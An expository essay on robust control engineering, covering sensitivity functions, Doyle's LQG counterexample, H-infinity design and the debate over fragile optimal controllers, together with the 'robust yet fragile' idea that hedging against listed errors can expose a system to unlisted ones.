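# Robust-yet-fragile systems: H-infinity control, highly optimized tolerance and what lies outside the uncertainty set

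## What it means to design for a stated set of errors

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs automatic controllers for machines nobody can describe exactly. Designers state in advance how wrong their description might be, then look for a controller that copes with every error in that set. Economists and AI researchers use the same idea when they pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The protection extends only to the stated errors. One body of theory holds that hardening a system against the problems its designers listed tends to make it more vulnerable to problems they did not list, and its proponents call such systems "robust yet fragile".

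The control theorist John Doyle links the two fields. He helped build modern robust control in the early 1980s, when researchers found a tractable way to include model error in a design problem (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, *Feedback Control Theory*, 1990). In 1998 he and the physicist Jean Carlson took this concern beyond engineering in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, which proposed a theory (HOT) in which optimizing for listed hazards brings "hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations".

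Calling a system robust means little without specifying what it is robust to. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define a property of a system as robust if it stays invariant under a set of perturbations. These terms must be specified for each case, and changing the set of perturbations can change the answer. The same power grid can therefore be robust to one set and fragile to another.

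### A feedback loop

Cruise control in a car is a familiar example of feedback. A sensor measures the speed, and the controller sets the throttle according to the error, which is the difference between the speed the driver has set and the measured speed. The controller also adds a second term that builds up for as long as the error lasts. When the car starts up a hill, it slows a little, and the accumulating term opens the throttle further until the speed recovers. At the top, the car runs slightly fast until the extra accumulation is gone. The controller needs no information about the hill because it works from the error alone. It also needs little information about the car. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) plot how cars with masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms respond to a command to go from 25 to 30 metres per second. All of them reach the new speed within about five seconds.

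Engineers call the system being controlled (here the car) the plant. The controller is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into actions on it. The designer chooses that rule using a nominal model, a single best description of the plant, such as a few equations for a 2,000-kilogram car on a dry road. The model is always wrong somewhere. Doyle and colleagues write that trusting a design on the real machine takes a "leap of faith", which good technique can make more manageable but never remove.

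Feedback can also make a system unstable. Corrections take time to act, so a controller that pushes hard against an error that is already shrinking will drive the car past its target, then push hard the other way. If each swing is bigger than the last, the loop is unstable. In a stable loop, bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors.

Engineers traditionally use two numbers to measure how far a stable loop is from that edge. The gain margin is the factor by which the feedback strength can change before the loop goes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. O'Reilly's *Process Control*, a textbook for chemical engineers, recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

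### Large and small values of S and T

A more detailed analysis treats a disturbance as a mixture of slow waves, such as rolling hills, and fast ones, such as ripples in the road. For each frequency, let L be the combined response of plant and controller to a wave that travels once around the loop. L is a complex number. Its size is the factor by which the wave grows or shrinks, and its angle measures the wave's delay. Two functions follow from L.

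S = 1/(1 + L)

T = L/(1 + L)

The sensitivity function S is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. If L is 9 at some low frequency, S is 0.1, so feedback reduces the disturbance's effect to a tenth. Where L is close to zero, S is close to 1 and feedback has almost no effect. Where the wave comes back at half its size and half a cycle late, L is −0.5 and S is 2, so feedback doubles the disturbance's effect. As L approaches −1, S grows without limit. At L = −1, a wave returns with exactly the size and timing that sustain it, and the loop is on the border of instability.

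S also measures how sensitive the loop is to errors in the model, which is how the function got its name. If the real plant differs from the model by some percentage, the loop's response to commands differs by S times that percentage. With L at 9, a plant that reacts 10 percent more strongly than the model changes the overall response by only about 1 percent. The exact formula, given in Lund University's lecture notes (2018), uses the S of the real loop, and the designer can only estimate that S from the model whose accuracy is in doubt.

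T, the complement of S, describes how the plant follows commands. The car follows the driver's commands when T is near 1 and does not respond to them when T is near zero. But T also determines how much sensor error reaches the output, and because S and T always add up to 1, they cannot both be small at the same frequency. Chen points out in *Essentials of Control Systems* that good disturbance rejection therefore lets sensor noise through. A cruise controller that holds its speed tightly on hills will also change the car's speed in response to speedometer errors.

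The peak of S over all frequencies is a stricter measure of safety than the gain margin or the phase margin. For a stable linear system, this peak is called the H-infinity norm of S. One divided by the peak is the shortest distance between L and −1. The gain and phase margins each measure that distance in only one direction, and Doyle and colleagues warn that both can be large even when a small combined change in gain and lag would make the loop unstable.

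A loop can have a gain margin of exactly 2.5 and a phase margin of exactly 60 degrees, which meet the textbook standard, and still have a frequency at which the wave comes back at 0.8 of its size and 170 degrees late. Strengthening the feedback by a quarter and adding 10 degrees of lag then makes L equal to −1 at that frequency, though each change is far inside its own margin. The peak of S would have given warning, since S is already almost 4 at that frequency before the changes. Both margins were correct, but one measures how much extra gain alone the loop can tolerate and the other how much extra lag alone, so neither covers the combination.

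### The uncertainty set and the worst case

Robust control's remedy was to state the errors together as an uncertainty set, the collection of models or disturbances that a design must withstand. For the cruise controller, the set might contain every car between 1,000 and 3,000 kilograms on every hill up to a certain grade. A controller provides robust stability if the loop is stable for every plant in the set, and H-infinity control offers this kind of guarantee.

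Choosing the set takes judgment, and the choice depends partly on mathematical convenience. Doyle and colleagues give the example of a motor with an unknown delay of up to a tenth of a second. The exact set of delayed motors is awkward to calculate with, so they enclose it in a bigger one. In the bigger set, the ratio of the true response to the nominal response at each frequency may lie anywhere in a disk around 1, and the disks widen as the frequency rises. This set contains all the delayed motors, along with many plants that no delay could produce. A controller designed for it must also protect against those extra plants, so the engineer may miss a controller that would do better on the delayed motors alone.

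Stability is pass-or-fail, but when outcomes vary by degree, the corresponding rule is worst-case design, which finds each action's worst outcome over the uncertainty set and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists apply this rule to sets of probability models, which they call ambiguity sets. For example, a builder might choose between a heavy roof, which wind cannot easily lift, and a light one, which is cheaper. The builder considers three models of the weather the house will face. The payoffs here are invented, and higher is better.

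| | Calm | Gale | Typhoon | Worst of three | Earthquake | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy roof | 7 | 6 | 5 | **5** | −10 | −10 |
| Light roof | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **1** |

With three models on the list, worst-case design selects the heavy roof. The builder gives up three points in calm weather and two in a gale, but the score never falls below 5. If the list also includes an earthquake, in which a heavy roof makes the house collapse, the choice switches to the light roof, even though the numbers in the first three columns are the same.

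A second builder, equally ignorant of earthquakes, gives the three kinds of weather equal weight and chooses the roof with the higher average. The light roof averages 6.3 and the heavy one 6, so this builder chooses the light roof and scores 4 in the earthquake. The first builder's hedge against typhoons caused the damage, because the weight that held the roof down in a typhoon crushed the house in the earthquake.

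A different fourth model could have given the opposite result. If the unlisted event were hail, with payoffs of 6 for the heavy roof and 2 for the light one, the heavy roof chosen as a hedge against typhoons would also have protected the house against a hazard its builder never considered. Whether the hedge helps or hurts depends on how the unlisted hazard acts on the feature that the hedge strengthened, and the decision rule does not determine this.

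Listing every possible error can make the set too large for worst-case design to distinguish between the options. If the builder adds a meteorite strike that scores −50 for both roofs, their worst cases are equal, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Three kinds of surprise

People use "unanticipated" for at least three different things, and they bear differently on whether hedging backfires.

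Sometimes the surprise is a listed disturbance that is larger than planned, as when a trailer brings the car to 4,000 kilograms and the designer had planned for 3,000. Engineers can analyze much of this case in advance. Doyle and colleagues define one stability margin as the largest factor by which the whole uncertainty set can grow before some plant in it destabilizes the loop. If that factor is 1.5, the loop stays stable when errors exceed their stated limits by less than 50%.

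A disturbance of a kind the design didn't list is harder to handle. Suppose the cruise-controlled car drives onto ice and slows down. The controller opens the throttle, and the wheels spin and lose what grip they had. Margins for mass or grade don't help, because they all assume that more throttle means more speed. The correction that would help on a hill does harm on ice, and it grows as the error persists.

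The design itself can also be flawed. If a programmer subtracts the two speeds in the wrong order, the car accelerates whenever it is already going too fast, on any road and at any mass. Alderson and Doyle give the example of the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight computer in case the main one failed. Shortly after launch, the same software fault crashed the backup and then, moments later, the main computer. The faulty code was left over from the Ariane 4 and wasn't needed during this phase of the flight.

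A failure of this last sort is weak evidence that hedging creates fragility, since an unhedged system can have bugs too. It is still some evidence, because the backup computer was a hedge against random hardware failures, and a fault shared by both machines was outside that set. Hedges also add parts, and Alderson and Doyle argue that most of the complexity in advanced systems is in the controls that make them robust, which creates more places where flaws can go unnoticed. Their argument is about technology and biology in general, and they don't measure how often it holds.

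### Cautious everywhere, or exposed?

A hedging agent here means one that chooses by worst-case design over an uncertainty set. It might be a central bank or an AI system. The question is what happens to the agent when something occurs outside that set.

One possibility is global caution, where the agent's protection inside the set also limits its losses outside, as the heavy roof did in the hail. The other is confident exposure, where the protection doesn't help outside the set, or makes the losses worse, but the agent still acts as if it were safe. A builder who knows that a heavy roof is dangerous in an earthquake, and sleeps elsewhere after the first tremor, is exposed but not confident. The builder in the table is confident, because the calculation puts the floor at 5 and will keep doing so until someone adds a column to the table.

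To judge whether hedging against a stated set of errors also protects a system outside that set, we have to compare how the hedged system and an unhedged one would fare under the same unlisted disturbance. The hedged system's failure is not enough evidence, because the unhedged one might have failed worse. If the hedged system loses less, the hedging helped outside the set. If it loses as much, the hedging gave no protection there, and if it loses more, the hedging did harm.

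Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, expect the harmful result to be common. They hold that robust-yet-fragile behaviour is inevitably tied to the specialized internal structure of complex systems and is not an accident of evolution or engineering. It can arise without a design mistake. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in living systems, argues that selection can favour a new component that creates a new weakness, as long as the conditions it guards against are frequent and harmful enough to outweigh the ones it makes dangerous. The same trade-off can be sensible for a designer. Whether it was a good one depends on how often the unlisted conditions occur, and a designer who left them off the list has no estimate of that.

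## Doyle's 1978 example: an optimal controller with almost no margin

By the 1970s control theorists could use the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method to compute the best possible controller for a plant under random disturbances, provided they had the plant's equations right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) examined how wrong the equations could be before such a controller lost stability. Its entire abstract is "There are none," meaning that the LQG method guarantees no margin for error in the equations.

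### An optimal controller and its estimator

The method is named for its assumptions. The plant's equations are linear, the cost is quadratic (it grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort), and the noise is Gaussian (random with a bell-curve distribution). The designer chooses how heavily to weigh errors against effort, then calculates the controller with the lowest average cost.

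If sensors measure the plant's whole state, meaning every variable needed to predict what it will do next, the best controller multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds up the results. This full-state controller has guaranteed stability margins, although nobody designed them into it. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) states that if the weights are positive and the cost function has no cross-terms between state and control, the phase margin is at least 60 degrees and the loop stays stable when the real gain is half the modelled one. The loop also tolerates any increase in gain. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, the MIT student P. K. Wong proved the gain part in 1975, and Safonov and Michael Athans added the phase part a year later.

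Sensors rarely measure every state, though. In the MIT course's laboratory, the magnetic levitation rig measures two of its three states and the propeller arm only one. LQG control estimates the states with a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one. The filter compares the sensor reading with the model's prediction and corrects its estimates by a fixed multiple of the difference. The controller then uses the estimates as if they were measurements. This combination is optimal when the model is right.

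A Honeywell research programme for the US Navy, which began in 1974 with Doyle as a consultant, assumed at the start that studying the full-state case would be enough. *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979) describes how it turned out. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which an LQG controller had already made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. They blame neglect of stability margins, which Rosenbrock and McMorran had warned about in 1971.

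### The two-state plant

Doyle's plant has two state variables, x1 and x2, a control input u and one sensor reading y. Random noise w pushes both states equally, and the sensor adds its own noise v.

rate of change of x1 = x1 + x2 + w

rate of change of x2 = x2 + m·u + w

y = x1 + v

The plant is unstable without control. The true strength of the input is m, which the design assumes is 1. The design minimizes the long-run average of q(x1 + x2)² + u², so a large q penalizes error heavily relative to control effort. The strength of w is sigma, and that of the sensor noise is 1.

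The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the gap between the actual and predicted sensor readings, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + sigma)

Combining the equations of plant, filter and controller gives a polynomial whose roots determine whether disturbances die away:

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + [2 + (d − 2)(f − 2)]s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df]

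The loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part. That requires every coefficient to be positive and the coefficients to satisfy one further inequality.

With q and sigma both at 60, f and d are both 10, and the polynomial becomes

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m)

The constant term is positive only for m below 1.01. The coefficient of s is positive only for m above 0.92, and the further inequality raises that lower limit to about 0.93. The loop is therefore stable only for m between about 0.93 and 1.01, and an input 1 percent stronger than the model assumes brings it to the stability limit. Full-state control with the same f of 10 has the polynomial s² + (10m − 2)s + 1, so it is stable for every m above 0.2.

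A steady input shows why a 1 percent increase in m is enough to stop the loop from settling. If m is 1.01, there is no noise, and the input is held at 1, the plant balances with x1 at 1.01 and x2 at −1.01, so the sensor reads 1.01. The filter's copy of the plant has an input strength of 1, and its estimate of x1 settles at 1. The filter multiplies the 0.01 gap between the reading and this estimate by 10, which puts its estimate of x2 at −1.1 instead of −1. The two estimates add up to −0.1, and the controller multiplies that by −10, which reproduces the original input of 1. The loop can therefore hold the plant away from its target indefinitely. If m is any higher, the offset grows, though slowly when m is only just above 1.01. At m = 1.02 the offset doubles about every 16 time units, while in the uncontrolled plant it would double in less than one.

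### Why the usual remedies made it worse

Doyle pointed out that the margins shrink as the designer penalizes control less or assumes more noise in the plant. Designers used both changes as rules of thumb for making a loop less sensitive.

The steady-input calculation explains why they backfire here. The filter multiplies the effect of a gain error by d and the controller multiplies it again by f, so the upper limit on m is 1 + 1/(df). Penalizing control effort less raises f, and assuming more noise raises d. If q and sigma are both 9,600, then f and d are both 100 and the loop fails as soon as m passes 1.0001. With full-state control, a lower penalty on control effort does help, because the lower limit on m is 2/f, which is 0.02 when f is 100. Engineers were applying the same remedy to controllers that estimate the state instead of measuring all of it.

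Reducing q and sigma doesn't solve the problem either. With both at 1, the stable gain range is 0.92 to 1.06. Because f and d never fall below 4, the upper limit never exceeds 1.0625, whatever weights the designer picks. A gain error of 6.25 percent can therefore destabilize the loop, which few engineers would accept.

When m is exactly 1, no other controller has a lower average cost for this plant. But the cost has no term for gain error, so minimizing it does not favor controllers that tolerate such errors. Raising sigma prepares the loop for larger random disturbances, and each increase lowers the upper limit on m. Here, hedging against the listed disturbances made the loop fail at gain errors, which were not on the list, that it would otherwise have survived. The example is direct evidence about optimizing for a list of disturbances but only indirect evidence about worst-case design,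 because LQG control minimizes an average and a hedging agent minimizes a worst case.

Doyle concluded only that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as their more traditional colleagues already did. He didn't say that LQG controllers are usually fragile.

### Fictitious noise

Doyle also suggested restoring the margins by designing the filter for fictitious noise. In the method Harvey and colleagues describe, the designer adds a large amount of this noise to the filter's model at the point where the control enters the plant. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, showed that as the noise grows, the loop approaches the full-state loop and regains its margins. Engineers call the method loop transfer recovery.

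This is consistent with the finding that more assumed noise reduced the margin, because the two kinds of noise enter at different places. In Doyle's plant the noise pushes both states equally, whereas a gain error acts only on x2, through the input. The table shows the stable range of m for both kinds of noise, with q = 1.

| Noise strength assumed in the filter design | Noise on both states equally | Noise at the control input only |
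|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| 1 million | 0.90 to 1.0002 | 0.52 to 6.05 |
| 1 trillion | 0.90 to 1.0000002 | 0.47 to about 168 |

Full-state control with the same q is stable for every m above 0.47, so the bottom right entry recovers nearly all of the full-state margin. The bottom left entry assumes the same amount of noise but has lost almost all of its upper margin. Noise at the input has the same form as the error that a wrong gain produces, so adding it to the list in effect adds a stand-in for gain error. A filter designed for this noise relies less on its prediction of the control's effect.

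Harvey and colleagues describe the repair as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the state estimate, because a filter tuned for imaginary noise is no longer optimal for the real noise. Ursu and Toader (2026), in *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator*, note that the recovery result also requires a minimum-phase plant, which roughly means one that doesn't first respond in the wrong direction.

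Even where recovery works for gain, it can make a design less robust to other changes. Ursu and Toader reproduce figures from an earlier study of an active suspension in which the mass it carries is uncertain. The LQG design tolerated any decrease in the mass but an increase of only 3.31 percent. Full-state control tolerated any decrease and an increase of 382 percent. The recovered design tolerated an increase of 523 percent but no decrease, so an engineer worried about overloading would have considered it a great improvement over the LQG design even though a lighter load would have made it unstable.

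### How typical is the example?

In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) call their version of Doyle's plant contrived, with no immediate physical application. But they add that similar sensitivity appears more generally in systems that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. They also give a stable plant with the same problem, so the sensitivity doesn't depend on the plant being unstable.

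They study controllers that learn the plant from data. In their version, the controller acts at regular intervals and must estimate the input strength from past experiments. They prove a lower limit on the extra cost of any learning method once data are plentiful. This limit rises steeply as sensor noise and the penalty on control shrink together. If both fall by a factor of 100, the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data to keep the extra cost the same, even though the cost of controlling a known plant barely changes. A better sensor makes the learning problem harder because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive, so small errors in the estimated input strength matter more. Fictitious noise helps here too, but it reduces performance somewhat once data are abundant.

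The 60-degree guarantee for full-state control applies only to controllers that act continuously. Lee and colleagues show that full-state controllers that act at intervals, as digital ones do, can have an arbitrarily small gain margin, so sampling can remove the guarantee just as estimation can.

Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, argues from Doyle's example that the margins of full-state control were something of a mathematical illusion, since the controller becomes exceptionally fragile to model error once it includes a statistically proper account of measurement uncertainty. This claim is broader than the example supports. The right-hand column of the table describes an equally proper filter for strong noise at the control input, and its margins are nearly as good as those of full-state control. The example does support the narrower conclusion that treating the noise correctly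 gives no assurance about the gain.

The problem still occurs in practice. Each detector of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has more than 300 controllers holding its optics in place, and the noise they inject can hide faint signals. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) used LQG control to find the least noisy way to control one of the patterns in which the mirrors of the detector's two arms can rotate out of alignment. The optimal solutions were at the edge of stability. They attribute this to several causes, including signal delays, noise levels that span 8 to 12 orders of magnitude, and the lack of any natural penalty on control effort, the cheap-control condition that also reduced the margins in Doyle's example. To get acceptable margins, they added a bound from H-infinity control, the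 field's main response to such failures. The resulting controllers resembled the ones that LIGO's engineers had been tuning by hand.

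## H-infinity control: what its guarantee covers

Doyle's 1978 controller minimized an objective that had no term for model error. H-infinity control includes this error in the design problem. The designer states how large the error may be at each frequency, and the method searches for a controller that keeps the loop stable for every error within those limits.

### From one known spectrum to a worst case

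H-infinity control goes back to George Zames, who pointed out in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981) that the optimal methods of the time assumed a disturbance with known statistics, while engineers often know only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for instance, the disturbance is often a narrow band of sound somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz, and the designer doesn't know which band. Engineers handled such cases by experience and rules of thumb, and Zames wanted to handle them by solving an optimization problem.

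H-infinity control minimizes the peak of the sensitivity function S instead of an average. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, calls this worst-case optimization, since the most damaging disturbance is a steady wave at the frequency where S peaks. The problem can also be read as a game between the designer and nature, an interpretation economists later took up. If the peak, which is the H-infinity norm of S, is 2, the output never has more than four times the energy of the disturbance, whatever the disturbance's mix of frequencies. The norm doesn't limit the output's highest momentary value by the same factor, because, as Scherer notes in *Theory of Robust Control*, a signal with little energy can still have a high peak.

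The unweighted peak of S is a poor quantity to minimize, though. Real plants and controllers respond weakly to very fast waves, so at high frequencies L approaches zero and S approaches 1, however good the controller is at low ones. The peak therefore can't fall below 1, and it doesn't show whether slow disturbances are reduced to a half or to a hundredth. Zames instead multiplied S by a weight, a function of frequency that the designer chooses, and minimized the peak of the product. If the weight is 10 at low frequencies and 0.5 at high ones, keeping the product below 1 keeps S below 0.1 for slow disturbances and below 2 for fast ones.

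Zames and Francis (1983), in *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, used weighted peaks of this kind to measure both disturbance rejection and robustness to plant errors. The early solutions relied on specialized function theory. Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, replaced this theory with matrix formulas that a computer can evaluate routinely. The designer picks a number γ and tests whether any controller can keep the norm below it. The test uses two Riccati equations, quadratic matrix equations like the two used to design an LQG controller. Such a controller exists if and only if both equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the solutions' product is less than γ². If one exists, the formulas give all of them. The designer can then lower γ until the test fails.

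In the 1988 conference version, the controller has as many state variables as the plant. The plant here includes the designer's weights, so elaborate weights produce controllers with many coefficients.

### The small-gain theorem and its converse

To guarantee stability, the designer describes the true plant as the model multiplied by an uncertain factor.

true plant = (1 + ΔW) × model

W is a second weight, the largest relative error expected at each frequency. Δ is the unknown part of that error and can be any stable system whose size never exceeds 1, so the error can have any size up to W and any phase.

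When a wave leaves Δ and travels around the rest of the loop, the model, the controller and the weight together multiply it by −WT, where T is the function that describes how the plant follows commands. If the size of WT is below 1 at every frequency, the wave comes back smaller each time, because Δ can't amplify it enough to make up the loss. All such waves die away, so the loop is stable. This is an application of the small-gain theorem, which holds that a loop made of stable parts is stable if its total gain stays below 1.

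The converse is also true for this set of errors. Doyle and colleagues prove it from an identity:

1 + (1 + ΔW)L = (1 + L)(1 + ΔWT)

The loop is on the border of instability when the left side is zero at some frequency. The factor 1 + L is never zero, because the loop is stable when the model is right. The other factor is zero only if ΔWT equals −1. If the size of WT reaches 1 at some frequency, a Δ of size 1 with the right timing makes ΔWT equal −1, and the wave sustains itself. So the loop stays stable for every error in the set if and only if the size of WT stays below 1 at every frequency. One divided by the peak size of WT is the exact factor by which the set could grow before some error in it made the loop unstable.

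The converse establishes only that some error at the boundary is harmful. Other errors of the same size, and even much larger ones, may be harmless. The theorem does not determine the effect of a disturbance outside the set.

The guarantee also requires that the model and the true plant have the same number of unstable poles (the terms in a plant's behaviour that grow without control), and that both be linear and not change over time. The wheels of a car on ice violate the second condition, and no choice of W can make them satisfy it.

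Engineers can get W from experiments. They measure the plant's response several times at many frequencies, fit a model, and make W at least as large as the biggest relative gap between the model and the measurements. This W covers the errors that appeared in the tests.

Robustness alone is a poor goal. Kwakernaak points out that if the plant is stable without control, and stays stable under every expected error, the most robust controller does nothing. T is then zero and none of these errors can destabilize the loop, but the controller also does nothing to reduce disturbances. An unstable plant needs control, and there maximizing robustness can lead to stronger control action.

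### A gain of 2 and a gain of 20

Consider a plant in which any deviation y feeds its own growth, with u as the control input and time in seconds.

rate of change of y = y + u

This plant has the transfer function 1/(s − 1). Without control, a deviation doubles about every 0.7 seconds. A controller that applies u = −ky, where y is the deviation, changes the growth rate from 1 to 1 − k, so the loop is stable for every k above 1.

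T is largest for very slow waves, where it equals k/(k − 1). If W is flat, with the same limit on relative error at every frequency, the loop tolerates errors up to 1 − 1/k, which is 50 percent for k = 2 and 95 percent for k = 20. The loop fails at this limit if the plant responds to control at 1/k of its modelled strength, because the control then only cancels the growth. The tolerance rises toward 100 percent as k grows, so a designer who optimizes against the flat set has a reason to raise k without limit.

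Suppose the real plant also contains two lags of 0.1 seconds that the model omits, perhaps one in the motor that applies the control and one in the sensor. Stability now depends on the roots of

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1)

All the roots have negative real parts only if k is above 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(k − 1), so k must be below 16.2. The loop settles with k = 2, but with k = 20 it oscillates with a period of 0.64 seconds, and the oscillations double in size about every 1.7 seconds.

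The design with more protection against a weak plant is the one that fails, because control action strong enough to stabilize a plant at one-twentieth of its strength is too strong for a full-strength plant that reacts late.

The lags are outside both flat sets, so the theorem's guarantee covers neither case. Comparing the relative error that the lags cause with the error each loop can tolerate at each frequency shows why the loop with k = 2 stays stable. The tolerance is one divided by the size of T at that frequency.

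| Frequency (radians per second) | Relative error caused by the lags | Tolerance with k = 2 | Tolerance with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 20% | 71% | 95% |
| 3 | 56% | 158% | 96% |
| 10 | 112% | 502% | 107% |
| 30 | 108% | 1,501% | 178% |

The flat figure of 50 percent is the k = 2 loop's tolerance at its weakest frequency. At 10 radians per second, the loop tolerates ten times as much. Raising k to 20 nearly doubles the tolerance for slow errors but cuts the tolerance for fast ones to about a fifth, a loss that the flat set doesn't reflect. The k = 20 loop falls short of the required tolerance by only a few percentage points, in a band around 10 radians per second, but the guarantee fails if the loop falls short at any frequency.

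Including the lags in the weight W fixes the design. If W equals the lags' relative error at each frequency, WT peaks at 1.04 for k = 20, which fails the test, and at 0.35 for k = 2, which passes. Values of k pass up to almost exactly 16.2, the true limit. If W also includes a 50 percent error in the plant's strength that can occur together with the lags, k = 2 also fails, but k = 4 passes. With the lags present, the k = 4 loop stays stable for any plant strength from a quarter of the modelled value to about four times it.

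The designer doesn't need to know about the motor and sensor lags to make this repair. Doyle and colleagues believe that every model used for feedback design should include some allowance for unmodelled behaviour, particularly at high frequency. A weight that rises well above 100 percent at high frequencies would rule out k = 20. It would cover fast behaviour that the model omits, but the designer still has to decide the frequency at which the rise begins.

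A gain of 20 does worse than a gain of 2 when the plant has an unmodeled lag, but it reduces the effect of some other disturbances that neither design accounts for. For example, a steady push on the plant's input shifts the output by 1/(k − 1) times the push, which is the full size of the push when k = 2 and a nineteenth of it when k = 20.

### Several errors at once

An uncertainty set can also be too large, like the one that contains the motor's possible delays. Kwakernaak notes that even one uncertain physical quantity may require a large W, and the loop can then fail the test even though no error that could actually occur would destabilize it.

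The remedy is structured uncertainty, in which the designer states where each error enters and keeps the errors separate. The matching measure is the structured singular value, mu. At each frequency, mu is one divided by the size of the smallest error of the stated form that would destabilize the loop. Mu is often hard to compute exactly, so engineers use upper and lower bounds.

An example from a NASA lecture on stability margins shows how much the assumed structure of the errors matters. The plant has two inputs and two outputs, and the second input moves the first output ten times as strongly as it moves the second. Each channel alone tolerates any loss of strength short of a complete one, any increase, and a delay of 1.57 seconds. If the errors in the two channels stay separate, the loop also tolerates any combination of relative errors below 100 percent, and mu peaks at 1. But the loop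 oscillates indefinitely if a fifth of the command meant for the first channel leaks into the second with its sign reversed. If the uncertainty set includes such leaks, mu's peak rises to about 5.

Both calculations are correct for their own sets. A designer who keeps the errors separate gets a less cautious controller and usually better performance, but has no protection against leaks. Engineers can use data to make this choice with less guesswork. NASA Tech Briefs describes using mu to estimate how much model error an aircraft can tolerate before it starts to flutter, a self-reinforcing structural vibration. The errors in that set come from differences between the predicted responses and those measured in flight.

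### The dispute over fragile controllers

All these guarantees assume that the controller, as built, matches its design. In practice, digital controllers round their numbers, electronic components have tolerances, and operators adjust settings. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) argued from examples that optimal and robust design methods can produce controllers that become unstable after "vanishingly small" changes in their own coefficients. Their examples included H-infinity, mu, H2 (average-cost methods, including LQG) and l1 designs (which limit the output's peak value). This fragility usually showed up as very poor gain and phase margins.

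Their first example came from Doyle and colleagues' textbook. The plant, (s − 1)/((s + 1)(s − 2)), is unstable without control. Even once a controller has stabilized it, its response to a steady command must first move in the wrong direction before it settles. Plants like this limit what any feedback can do, as Bode's integral limits feedback more generally. The textbook problem is to find how far the plant's gain can rise above its modelled value of 1 while a single controller still stabilizes it. Doyle and colleagues prove that no controller can stabilize the plant for every gain from 1 to 4, and they show how to design one for the range from 1 to 3.5.

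Keel and Bhattacharyya's version of this controller becomes unstable if the plant's gain falls by 0.08 percent or if the loop has 0.17 degrees of extra phase lag. By their measure, it tolerates coefficient changes of only about 0.00002 percent. For comparison, they designed a much simpler controller without optimization, and it was far less fragile.

The control theorist P. M. Mäkilä replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998) that the problem was already well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that a different optimization criterion or a different implementation would remove the fragility. For example, engineers can build a long controller as a chain of short blocks, which is usually less sensitive to small errors than one long formula. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with every objection in an answer printed with the comment. They returned to the subject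 in a tutorial, *Robustness and fragility of high order controllers* (2016).

Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, first examined the measure used by Keel and Bhattacharyya, who had found the smallest change to the whole list of coefficients that would destabilize the loop and divided its size by the size of the list. This measure is misleading when the coefficients differ greatly in scale. One of the examples, a mu controller for a magnetic suspension, has coefficients ranging from about 1,500 to almost 10¹⁸. The measure gave a tolerance of roughly 10⁻¹³ percent, but the destabilizing change altered the coefficient of about 1,500 by 80 percent and left the others almost unchanged. The change looked tiny only because the calculation compared it with the largest coefficient.

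Moreira and Basilio then calculated how far all the coefficients could vary together, each by up to the same percentage. The tolerance was 6.58 percent for the magnetic suspension, about 45 trillion times the earlier figure, but rose only to 0.04 percent for the textbook plant. They also report that Mäkilä had found a calculation error in Keel and Bhattacharyya's controller, and that the corrected version tolerates 0.14 percent. The table compares four controllers for the textbook plant.

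| Controller | Stable range of plant strength | Change tolerated in every coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook design, as first calculated | 0.9992 to 3.5 | 0.04% |
| Textbook design, corrected | 0.9965 to 3.5 | 0.14% |
| Keel and Bhattacharyya's simple controller | 0.79 to 1.25 | 11.2% |
| Controller with the lowest peak of S | 0.75 to 1.50 | 14.2% |

The last controller is also an H-infinity design, but its objective is to reduce the peak of S, which protects against weaker plants, stronger plants and extra lag together. Moreira and Basilio conclude that the fragility came from a bad objective. The textbook design was optimized only to tolerate increases in plant strength, and this removed nearly all its tolerance for decreases.

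Multiplying the corrected textbook controller by 1.87 would have been an even smaller repair. This moves its stable range from 0.9965–3.5 to about 0.53–1.87. The optimization had found a wide range but put the modelled plant at its lower edge, because the problem included no plant weaker than the model. Doyle and colleagues mention that, after rescaling, the same method handles a range with any lower limit.

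Marques (1999), in the University of Cape Town thesis *The robustness of H-infinity control*, designed an H-infinity controller for a simple robot arm. The controller was fragile by Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, but the sensitivity involved only its leading coefficients, which would have had to change by far more than 1,000 percent to cause instability. The digital controller worked on the real arm, and so did a version with heavily altered coefficients.

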